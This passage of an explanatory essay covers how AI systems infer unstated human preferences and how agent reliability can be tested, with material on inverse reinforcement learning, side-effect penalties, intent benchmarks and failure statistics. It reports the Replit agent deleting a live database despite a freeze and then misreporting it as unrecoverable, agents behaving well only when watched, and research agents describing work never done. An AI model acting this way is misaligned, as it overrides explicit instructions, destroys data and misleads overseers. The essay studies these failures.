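But people also make systematic mistakes. A robot that expected only random errors would infer that someone who forgets an umbrella every rainy morning enjoys getting wet. A better method would infer people's goals and their typical mistakes together, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing behaviour is not enough to tell the two apart.

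They describe a person as a reward function R, which scores each thing the person could do, paired with a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's good sense, biases and forgetfulness. For any planner p, they define an opposite planner −p, which does with a reward R whatever p would do with −R. So −p with −R produces the same behaviour as p with R.

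Suppose a manager always files contracts rather than binning them. One explanation is that the manager's reward function R gives +1 for filing and −1 for binning, and the manager picks the option with the highest score. In that case, the manager wants the contracts kept and is good at getting what they want. Another explanation is that the manager's reward function is −R, so filing scores −1 and binning scores +1, and the manager always picks the option with the lowest score. This would mean that the manager wants the contracts destroyed and gets it wrong every time. Watching the manager for longer will not show which explanation is right, because both imply the same choice in every possible situation.

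Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not work here either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and adding two minus signs hardly lengthens a program. Other absurd explanations may be even shorter than the sensible one. For example, the manager might want nothing and just behave this way, or might want whatever they do and never make a mistake. A sensible explanation has to include many details about human error, such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that they argue for, but do not prove, the claim that these absurd explanations are shorter, but the problem with R and −R does not depend on it.

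The fix is to add what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as sensible behavior. One might be that people usually choose the better option when the choice is easy and they are not in a hurry, which would rule out the manager who gets everything backwards. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about who has made a mistake.

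Looking inside the decision-maker may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand and decides to stay in. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confident play that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to stay in. If Alice were a program, an engineer could check whether it calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's play. This works only if a variable with a name like "card estimate" really is an estimate based on the cards.

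The result limits what a system can learn from observation alone, but it does not prove that machines cannot learn what people want. A language model probably learns many of the needed assumptions from text in which people say they forgot something or regret a purchase. But taking regret as a sign of a mistake is itself an assumption, since under the backwards explanation the expression of regret would be one more thing the person got wrong.

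A system can also distort its own evidence about what people want. If it shows people manipulative advertisements and they buy the product, it may conclude that they wanted the product all along.

### A person who helps the robot learn

In the work described so far, the robot only watches. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the problem as a game played by a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it.

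In this game, a robot that sees someone enjoying coffee learns to make coffee for that person, not to seek coffee for itself. Because its reward depends on something it does not know, the robot has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction. The person has a reason to teach. A manager working alone would drop ten contracts into a drawer at once. With the robot watching, it may be better to hold one up, put it in a labelled folder and leave the other nine to the robot, which is slower at first but makes the goal clearer.

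The method still needs a model of how the person's actions depend on what they want, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it too. The method also fails if the robot's list of possible goals leaves out the true one, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability that starts at zero.

### And leave the rest alone

Someone who says "Clear the table" usually also wants the rest of the room left alone, but doesn't say so. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a household robot in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. Alice asks the robot to go to a purple door but doesn't mention the vase on the shortest path. If the robot is rewarded only for reaching the door, it will walk straight through the vase.

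They call such unstated wishes frame properties, by analogy with the frame problem, but the two problems are different. A program with suitable axioms can correctly prove that the shortest path breaks the vase and leaves the carpet intact, but this gives it no reason to avoid that path. A robot designed to protect every object in the room may still break the vase if it predicts its own movements badly. The defaults also differ. Inertia is a good rule for prediction, but people want some things to change without having to ask. For example, the manager would be glad if the robot also washed the coffee cups.

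One way to encode "leave the rest alone" is to subtract a penalty for side effects:

score = task reward − λ × amount of change

The number λ (lambda) sets the penalty for each unit of change. Suppose the direct path to the door earns 10 points but breaks the vase, which counts as one unit of change, while a detour earns 8 points and changes nothing. The direct path scores higher if λ is 1 (9 to 8), but the detour scores higher if λ is 3 (8 to 7).

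The designer also has to decide what counts as change. The simplest penalty is based on how much the room differs from how it looked at the start. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which penalises a robot for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. This rule penalises breaking a vase because no later action can make the vase intact again. Alexander Turner's approach penalises changes in the robot's ability to achieve other goals.

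Shah and colleagues suggest using the state of the room as evidence of what Alice wants, because she has been living there and its state is partly the result of her choices. Suppose a person who did not care about the vase would have a 50% chance of breaking it each time they crossed the room, while a person who cared would never break it. The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that Alice cares and the information that she has crossed the room three times. If she did not care, the vase would have had only a one in eight chance of surviving, so seeing it intact raises the probability that she cares to about 0.89. The carpet provides little evidence about whether she minds people walking on it, because it would look the same either way.

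Their algorithm applies this reasoning to every past that could have led to the present room. It finds the reward that makes the room's current state most likely, then adds this to the reward for the stated task. They compared it with two of the penalties in small simulated worlds:

| World | Stated task only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
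| Vase on the direct path | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | Failed | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Apples to harvest, with no stated task | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Train that needs a new battery, which the stated task omits | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Vase far from Alice's usual route | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |

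With the simple penalty, the robot broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. In the battery world, both penalties counted taking a battery as damage, so the robot let the train stop. The new algorithm inferred from the missing battery and the running train that Alice wanted the train to run. It also inferred that she disliked having spare batteries, since the evidence was consistent with both preferences.

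The last row shows the method's main weakness. Alice would never have gone near the distant vase, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked through it. The penalties protected that vase because they do not depend on what Alice did. Combining the two approaches therefore seems sensible, with a penalty for irreversible changes wherever the room gives little evidence of what people want.

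These worlds were very simple. Shah and colleagues gave the robot the exact effects of every action and a handmade list of features such as "number of broken vases", and their algorithm had to consider every possible past. A follow-up, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), replaced that calculation with a neural network that simulates backwards, so the method could work outside small grids. It concludes that the state of the environment cannot fully replace other information about what people want. A room that Alice has just moved into, for instance, would reflect the previous tenant's choices.

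### Agents that must discover what the user left out

Today's agents rarely receive a handmade reward. They get a sentence in English and a set of tools, and they have to find out the rest. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested this with 205 scenarios based on actions available on an iPhone. Each has a simple request and an unstated requirement that the agent can discover by looking around. The requirements fall into four groups:

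- **Unstated goals.** A user who turns on "Do Not Disturb" for a medical appointment may still want calls from emergency contacts.
- **Irreversible harm.** "Delete old documents to free up space" does not cover active projects or files without a backup.
- **Privacy.** Before forwarding an email thread to a new supplier, the agent should remove internal comments about prices.
- **Accessibility.** A user with poor eyesight who wants help setting up a video call may also need larger text.

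In one scenario, a user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, each using one of the colleague's earbuds. Besides connecting the earbuds, the agent has to combine the stereo channels, because otherwise each person would hear only one. It also has to centre the balance, which is set heavily to one side on the phone, and restart the podcast, which pauses when the channels are combined. In the published example, the agent did all of this.

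Claude Opus 4.5 simulated the phone by following written rules that the agent could not see, and GPT-5.2 judged whether the agent had met each condition. A model passed a scenario only if it met every condition. These are some of the results:

| Model | Scenarios passed | Average share of conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | 68.0% |
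| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 27.3% | 58.4% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 4.9% | 37.8% |

GPT-5.2-pro's 48.3% was the best result among 16 models, but the scenarios were selected to be difficult, so the score does not mean that the model misunderstands half of what people ask. A language model wrote the first drafts and revised each one until another model failed it. After human experts had reviewed the scenarios, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only those that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had fully passed. The second condition ensured that every scenario was possible to pass, but the first removed all the requests that every model handled well, which may include most of what people ask for.

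The selection may also have affected the ranking. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter name GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for this filter, but not GPT-5.2-pro, so the scenarios may be slightly harder for the three named models. The gap between GPT-5.2-pro and GPT-5 is within the margin of error anyway.

To find out what went wrong, they examined 156 attempts in which a model had met some of the conditions and could have discovered the rest. Agents often acted without first checking things like the user's calendar. This is a failure to gather evidence, and better inference can't fix it because an agent can't take account of a calendar entry it never reads. Some agents turned on the main feature but missed a setting it depended on, and others changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary. Longer reasoning hardly helped, adding about 1.5 percentage points for GPT-5.2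 and Claude Opus 4.5.

People may also disagree about what the user wanted. In the earbud scenario, the user may have set the volume to favour one side because they hear poorly in one ear. If so, the agent should restore the setting after the podcast, but it can pass without doing so. Two independent experts had to agree that each requirement was a shared expectation, which reduces the problem, though Sirdeshmukh and Wetter accept that expectations may differ between cultures and age groups.

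Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 came out later and would probably do better, but progress has not been steady. GPT-5.1 passed 20.5% of the scenarios, less than half as many as GPT-5.

### Deciding how far to look

If agents fail because they don't check their surroundings, developers could make them check everything, but this is slow and can expose private information. *AURA* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) describes an agent that first estimates how much a question leaves unsaid. In its example, a user who asks "where is Lin Wei?" may want to know whether Lin Wei is free to talk.

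1. Before using any tools, a language model lists what else the user might need and gives the question a gap score from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means that the literal answer is enough.
2. The score sets a limit on how many checks the agent may make, from none for a score below 0.2 to five for a score of 0.8 or more.
3. The agent makes its checks, stopping early if it has found enough, and then answers.

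The question "Where is Lin Wei?" scored 0.6, which allowed three checks. The agent stopped after two, when it found that Lin Wei was in the café but busy.

On 100 such questions in a simulated town, AURA covered more of the users' unstated needs than an agent without this step, by a small but statistically significant 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards, as both the agent and the judge. The limit on checks worked better alone than with the rest of the system, and the gap score was a poor predictor of how much the checks would help. AURA therefore seems to benefit more from being prompted to look further than from accurately estimating what the user wants.

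AURA's clearest advantage was restraint. On plain factual questions, it made an average of 1.4 checks, while an agent that always used every tool made eight and was somewhat more accurate (77% against 70%). On 30 questions involving sensitive information, AURA never used a forbidden tool, while two competing methods with similar accuracy did so on 26% and 79% of them. Restraint matters here because a user's unstated need may conflict with someone else's. For example, Lin Wei may not want an assistant to tell colleagues about her mood.

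### When to ask

An agent can also ask the user what they want. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter did not allow this, because many agents work in the background, where interruptions are unwelcome, but they recognise that knowing when to ask is an important skill.

Whether the robot should ask depends on how bad each mistake would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose the robot is 93% sure that the manager wants the contracts kept. The penalty is 1,000 points for binning contracts the manager needs, 1 for leaving out contracts the manager wanted gone, and 5 for interrupting the manager. The expected penalty for leaving the contracts out is about 0.07, far less than the 5 for asking, so the robot should leave them and say nothing. Now suppose that visitors from a rival firm are due, which raises the penalty for leaving out unwanted contracts from 1 to 100. The expected penalty for leaving them out rises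 to about 7, so the robot should ask.

A robot that is wrongly 99% sure would put that cost at only 1 and would not ask. Overconfidence therefore makes an agent guess wrongly and also stops it from checking.

Asking people what they want is also hard to do well. *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin et al., 2026) studies interviews in which a language model asks a client what they want from a new website. When a model simply chats, its early questions tend to be generic and it misses many unstated requirements. Experienced human analysts work through a mental list of topics, so the researchers had a model build a similar list from descriptions of earlier projects. For a client who wants to search for stocks and produce reports, the list might lead from "content" to "search" to "which filters do you need?" The program starts with the topics closest to the client's request, reorders them after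 each answer and drops any branch the client rejects.

On 101 website projects, this method discovered up to 33% more unstated requirements than earlier methods, and its questions were more efficient. The result is encouraging for familiar kinds of work, where past projects show what people tend to forget. A list may not help with an unusual request, because nobody would have put the topic that mattered most on it.

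### Knowing what people want and doing something else

Better inference of what the user wanted would not have prevented a well-known accident in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. It deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. The agent then reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin was able to restore it. Replit apologised and announced a stricter separation between test and live databases.

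The instruction covered the data, so the agent did not have to guess that Lemkin wanted to keep it. The agent may have lost track of the instruction during a long session, which would be a failure of skill. Or its drive to finish the task may have outweighed the instruction. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but this is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without access to what led to its action.

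People worried about this kind of failure long before language models. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines a device that brings about whatever future its user describes. If a user whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be far from the building's centre, the device may throw her out. The device also has a button for users who regret their wish, and it avoids futures in which anyone presses the button. In one such future, a burning beam kills the user before they can press it.

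An obvious reply is that any machine clever enough to be dangerous would also understand what the user meant. In 2013 Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered that the genie knows but doesn't care. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Programmers must give a system its goal at the start, when it is too simple to understand them.
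2. The goal they write down will differ from what they really want, because they do not fully understand human values themselves.
3. The system may later become intelligent enough to see the difference.
4. It will still act on the goal it has, and seeing the difference gives it no reason to change that goal.

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that language models have weakened this case. MIRI's researchers had expected it to be difficult both to specify what people value in a usable form and to make a system pursue it. Barnett thinks GPT-4 went a long way towards solving the first problem. When asked whether an outcome is good or bad, it usually answers about as well as an ordinary person, and it tends to do what people mean. In 2017, Nate Soares of MIRI had used the film *Fantasia*, in which a magic broom told to fill a cauldron floods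 the room, as a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future systems to fail dramatically at such tasks.

Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about people, or that MIRI thought a superintelligent system would be unable to understand them. Yudkowsky nevertheless replied to Barnett's post that the argument missed the point, because MIRI had always expected advanced systems to predict human judgements well. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because developers must get all of it into a system's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into the system's predictions. He compared GPT-4's progress to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be part of the machine if anyone could build one but are not the main obstacle. He conceded that MIRI had not expected anything like GPT-4.

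Another critic pointed out that a short program could also phone a random person and ask what is good, but nobody thinks this solves the problem. Barnett's defenders answered that a person on the phone would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. A further objection was that greater knowledge makes every goal easier to specify, including bad ones. The important question is whether training is more likely to produce the right goal than a wrong one that earns the same reward.

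Some commenters questioned the distinction. One asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without sharing them. Another thought that current models do care about people's preferences, but doubted that they would still care in new situations or under much stronger pressure to achieve results.

Barnett seems right about the first difficulty. The first step of Bensinger's argument does not fit language models well, because developers train them on a vast amount of human writing before training them to act. A developer can now tell a model to do what the user intends, and the model will have a workable idea of what that includes. But Yudkowsky is right that this does not settle what guides the model's actions. For example, the agent deleted the database even though Lemkin's instruction was clear.

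Good behaviour is limited evidence of a system's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a system that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice. Researchers studying an AI system face the same difficulty as the robot watching the manager. If an agent always keeps contracts while someone is watching, it may be acting on what the manager wants, or it may have learned to avoid correction. Researchers can try to find out which by testing it when it has no sign that anyone is watching. They can also examine its internal workings, as an engineer might examine Alice's poker program, but a neural network has no variable names to suggest what each part does.

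## What testing can show about reliability

People can run an agent many times and count its failures even when they cannot tell what it is trying to achieve. They can then use the count to calculate how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. This upper limit is often higher than people expect, even for an agent that has never failed.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has the same probability p of failing on every run, and the runs are independent. Its chance of completing n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean runs, a tester can ask how large p could be before such a record would be surprisingly lucky. By convention, that means a chance of 5%:

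(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Taking logarithms of both sides gives −np ≈ −3, or

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 300 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. A tester needs about three million clean runs to support a claim of no more than one failure in a million, roughly the level that Bloomfield and Rushby suggested for assurance. A single failure along the way raises the number of runs needed to about 4.7 million.

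A system has to be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. One that just meets a claim of one failure in a million runs has only a 5% chance of completing three million without a failure. Even one that fails on average once in ten million runs has a 26% chance of failing at least once during the test.

The rule also assumes that the runs come from the conditions of use, that the system stays the same, and that someone notices every failure. Testers often break the first assumption by repeating the same tasks. Li and colleagues' 10,140 runs, for example, are 20 repeats of 507 office tasks. GPT-6 Astra usually got the same result each time it repeated a task, so the repeats revealed little about how it would do on a new one. If an agent passed every run, counting all the runs would give a misleadingly low bound of 0.03%, while counting each task once would give 0.6%.

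### Ultra-high reliability

One failure in a million is far too many for some purposes. Regulators have required certain equipment in civil aircraft to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to confirm such figures. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of more than a million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and they would need about three failures for a sound statistical test.

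Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. In one experiment, a program's probability of failing on an input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target for a system that handles ten inputs a second. Finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years of testing.

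Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority's output. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Confirming independence for a highly reliable system would take as long as testing the whole system, because testers would have to wait for joint failures.

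This matters for AI because developers often have one agent check another's work. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a review from September, cites experiments in which agents built on the same language model tended to fail together. If an agent and its checker each miss 1% of errors, both may therefore miss more than the one in 10,000 expected if their failures were independent.

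Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can run each test in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to about 16 months. They set such systems aside because their subject was software that controls machines in real time, but an agent that handles a few insurance claims a day is closer to the exception. However, someone also has to decide whether each result is right, which may take much longer than running the test.

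Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini had reached a similar conclusion in a paper they submitted in 1990. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they judged that the earlier paper's basic message was still valid. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more tests, but engineers then had to ask whether the simulator was accurate and whether the program that marked the answers was right. Littlewood and Strigini also explained that they had never set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, beyond which nobody could justify a claim, though other writers had often credited them with one. What engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence they can collect about it.

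"Infeasible" therefore applies to extreme claims about complex software, not to every attempt to measure reliability. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. A business that can accept one mistake in 1,000 bookings needs about 3,000 bookings without a mistake as evidence, which is feasible to collect.

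### Why missing common sense weakens a clean record

The failures in the earlier sections give another reason for caution, and extra computing power does not remove it.

1. Testers write cases for the situations they foresee.
2. Failures of common sense often depend on a fact that nobody thought to list, such as that the papers on a table are unsigned contracts.
3. Cases that depend on such facts are therefore rarer in tests than in use.
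4. A clean record in tests may not carry over to use.

Testing only foreseen kinds of request can greatly understate how often an agent fails. Suppose an office agent handles every foreseen kind of request perfectly but always fails on an unforeseen kind that makes up one request in 1,000. In use, it would fail on one request in 1,000, but three million clean runs on foreseen requests would seem to support a claim of one failure in a million, a rate 1,000 times lower.

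The argument applies to tests that people design. If the three million runs were instead a random sample of real requests, about 3,000 would be of the unforeseen kind, and their failures would appear in the results.

But whoever marks the results may lack the same fact as the agent. If a tester checks only that the table is bare, a robot that throws away the contracts passes. Littlewood and Strigini described this problem with the marking program, and here it hides the failures that testers most need to see. Missing common sense can therefore weaken both the choice of test cases and the marking.

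AI tools that do well in their developers' own tests sometimes do poorly in use. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool that the health-software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's internal validation but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. Hospitals and validation data can differ in many ways, so the gap does not prove that the tool lacked common sense.

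Once someone has identified a dangerous kind of case, testers can concentrate on it. Pan and colleagues call this accelerated testing, and their examples include corrupted data and faulty tools. Suppose one request in 1,000 involves papers that look like rubbish but are not. If an agent handles 3,000 such requests without a mistake, its failure rate on them is at most about one in 1,000, so they cause at most about one failure per million requests overall. Testing this danger with ordinary requests would take about three million runs to provide the same evidence. This saving is available only for dangers that someone has already identified.

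### The human driving test

People license human drivers after much less testing. Britain's practical driving test takes about 40 minutes. If a candidate makes no serious mistakes in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three serious mistakes per 40 minutes, or 4.5 an hour. Nobody would license a driver on that evidence alone.

A driving test can be short because examiners assume that the candidate shares their common sense. An ordinary adult can work out that a child may follow a ball into the road, or that a cyclist who has disappeared behind a van is still there, so the examiner only needs to check that the candidate can control a car and knows the rules. A self-driving car that completed the same route equally well would get the same result, but the examiner would not have the same reason to assume that it could make these inferences.

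The assumption about people is not perfect. New drivers crash more often than experienced ones, and the law also relies on penalties and insurance to keep drivers careful. But the assumption rests on evidence as well as faith in common sense. Millions of people have passed similar tests and then driven for decades, so we know roughly how dangerous a newly licensed driver is. This suggests that we could learn roughly how dangerous a machine is from a large enough record of its use, whether or not it has anything like common sense.

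### What field records can replace

Field records are more useful for judging machines than people. We can learn only a little about one person's driving from another's, but every car in a fleet can run the same software, so their miles can be pooled. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to support the claim that it does no worse. Ten thousand cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would cover that distance in just over seven months. The record would include odd situations about as often as they occur on those roads, even if nobody had foreseen them.

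This is a strong reply to the argument from common sense, and some researchers already treat the matter as settled for cars. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) refers in passing to resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans", though it gives no figures there.

A field record applies only to the conditions that produced it. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a stated operating domain, and evidence, and that the evidence is valid only while those conditions remain materially unchanged. Miles driven in dry, sunny cities are little evidence of how a car will drive on ice. Software updates raise a similar problem, because the 300 million miles were driven with the old version. Developers can argue that an update did not affect most of what the record covers, but that argument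 depends on understanding the change rather than on the number of miles driven. Because the cars share software, a situation that causes one to fail may cause the whole fleet to fail, whereas human drivers make different mistakes.

What people count also matters. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements (exits from self-driving mode, not crashes) that four companies reported while testing self-driving cars on California's roads from December 2017 to November 2019.

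| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | No clear change |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | Down 7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | Down 14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | No clear change |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove much further. Pan and colleagues could not distinguish any trend in Waymo's rate from chance after allowing for how unevenly its disengagements were spread over the months. A simple statistical model would have suggested that the rate was falling slightly.

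Cruise improved on this measure, but in October 2023 one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian along the road. The earlier record came from older software and counted how often cars left self-driving mode, so it was unlikely to show how a car with nobody at the wheel would behave after a collision. A disengagement count can also miss dangerous driving if nobody takes over.

For software agents, even this kind of record is missing. Incident registries don't include the number of tasks that agents completed without an incident. The deleted database at Replit, for example, shows that such an accident can happen, but not how often. Pan and colleagues want developers to log each failure alongside the hours of work or tool calls, the software version and the permissions in force.

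They would also count some correct answers as failures, such as those reached by invalid reasoning, and count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands the case to a person. This is sensible for an agent that will act again, since bad reasoning that worked once may not work next time. But it makes marking harder, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached the answer.

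### Twelve measures for agents

Until such logs exist, people have to rely mainly on controlled tests, which can at least measure more than the share of tasks an agent completes. Rabanser and colleagues drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Question | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|---|
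| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, and cost |
| Robustness | Does it cope with ordinary changes? | Tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination and a score that combines them |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance and severity of harm |

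Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident about its successes than its failures. An agent that reports 70% confidence every time and succeeds on 70% of tasks is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help users choose which results to check.

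Outcome consistency has a simple formula. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the variance of its results is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting from 1 gives

C = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64 on that task, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Agents that always succeed and agents that always fail both score 1, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy. The final score is the average over all tasks.

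Rabanser and colleagues estimated p, an agent's success rate on a task, from five runs, which makes agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent with a 90% success rate has a 59% chance of succeeding in all five runs and getting a perfect consistency score of 1. Its score from five runs would average about 0.71, compared with the 0.64 calculated from its true success rate.

The researchers tested 15 models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers repeated tasks, reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data.

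Overall reliability improved only a little across 24 months of new models, moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The details were uneven:

- **Consistency** remained low. Agents usually chose similar types of action each time but varied the order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.
- **Robustness** to faulty tools and changed formats was high for most models, yet rewording an instruction without changing its meaning still hurt many of them.
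- **Calibration** improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse for some of the newest models.
- **Safety** improved too. The newest models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The researchers left safety out of the overall score because an average could hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

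Reliability would need no separate measurement if models always succeeded, because they would then also be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Until that changes, agents with similar averages can still differ in consistency as much as GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 did on the office tasks. Newer models may be more consistent. GPT-6 Astra, which is not among the 15, would average at least about 0.75 on this formula, because its result never varied on three-quarters of the office tasks and each of those scores 1.

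The study is useful for comparing agents but too small to support claims about rare failures. Its τ-bench results come from 26 tasks, because other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. An agent that passed all 26 could still plausibly fail on up to 11% of similar tasks. On the full set, a confident agent with the right answer could lose points for overconfidence because the answer key was wrong. The researchers also used only one harness for each benchmark and had a language model judge safety violations.

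None of the twelve metrics specifically measures missing common sense. Rewording an instruction doesn't change the information in it, so an agent could give the same answer to every version and still wrongly choose to walk to the car wash each time. Paired questions, in which a small edit changes the right answer, test for missing common sense more directly.

### Work that is hard to check

A program can check how an AI handled thousands of refunds, but an expert may need days to judge one research paper. Kapoor and colleagues argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first evaluation of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

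Other results from October 2026 support them. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a benchmark for which scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for following up their own work, with conditions that a good paper had to meet. Nine leading agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Meeting every condition is a strict standard, so the papers were not necessarily worthless. The integrity failures are more worrying, since a reader who saw only the finished paper might trust it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that agents trying to invent a new training method achieved at most 15% of the gains from one that human researchers had developed.

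Ease of checking does not always explain how well AI agents perform. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own research agents. They completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, including 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models, even though people can test code fairly easily.

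There is also evidence that AI is improving quickly at open-ended work. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people mistake AI being worse at a task for AI not improving at it. Todd finds rapid progress in nearly every area where it has been measured, including philosophical reasoning, and estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. Research taste and creative writing may be improving more slowly. Models also apply some of what they learn on easily checked tasks to other tasks.

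Both sides could be right, because a gap can widen for a time while performance improves on both kinds of task. But faster progress would not by itself be good evidence of reliability. Even if all 135 research papers had been excellent, the failure rate could still be as high as about 2% by the rule of three, and experts would have to read about three million papers to support a claim that only one in a million fails.

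## What proofs and assurance arguments can show

A proof can sometimes cover every case, while testing covers only a sample. *Provably Safe AI*, written by a supporter of this approach, describes a neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method translated the network's algorithm into a Python program, and the researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training set. The proof applies to the Python program, so it covers the network only if the translation was faithful.

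Formal verification means proving that a program meets a specification, which is an exact description of what it should do. When a program acts on the world, the proof also needs a model of that world. This hardly matters for a program that adds numbers, but for a robot clearing a table, someone has to specify what the robot may change and model what else its actions will affect. That raises the same problems that logicians met in the 1960s.

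### Specifying what must not change

Programmers often specify a procedure with a precondition, which must be true before it runs, and a postcondition, which must be true afterwards. Logicians write {P} C {Q} to mean that if P is true and program C runs to the end, Q will be true. For example, a bank might specify a transfer like this:

- **Before:** account A holds at least the amount to be transferred.
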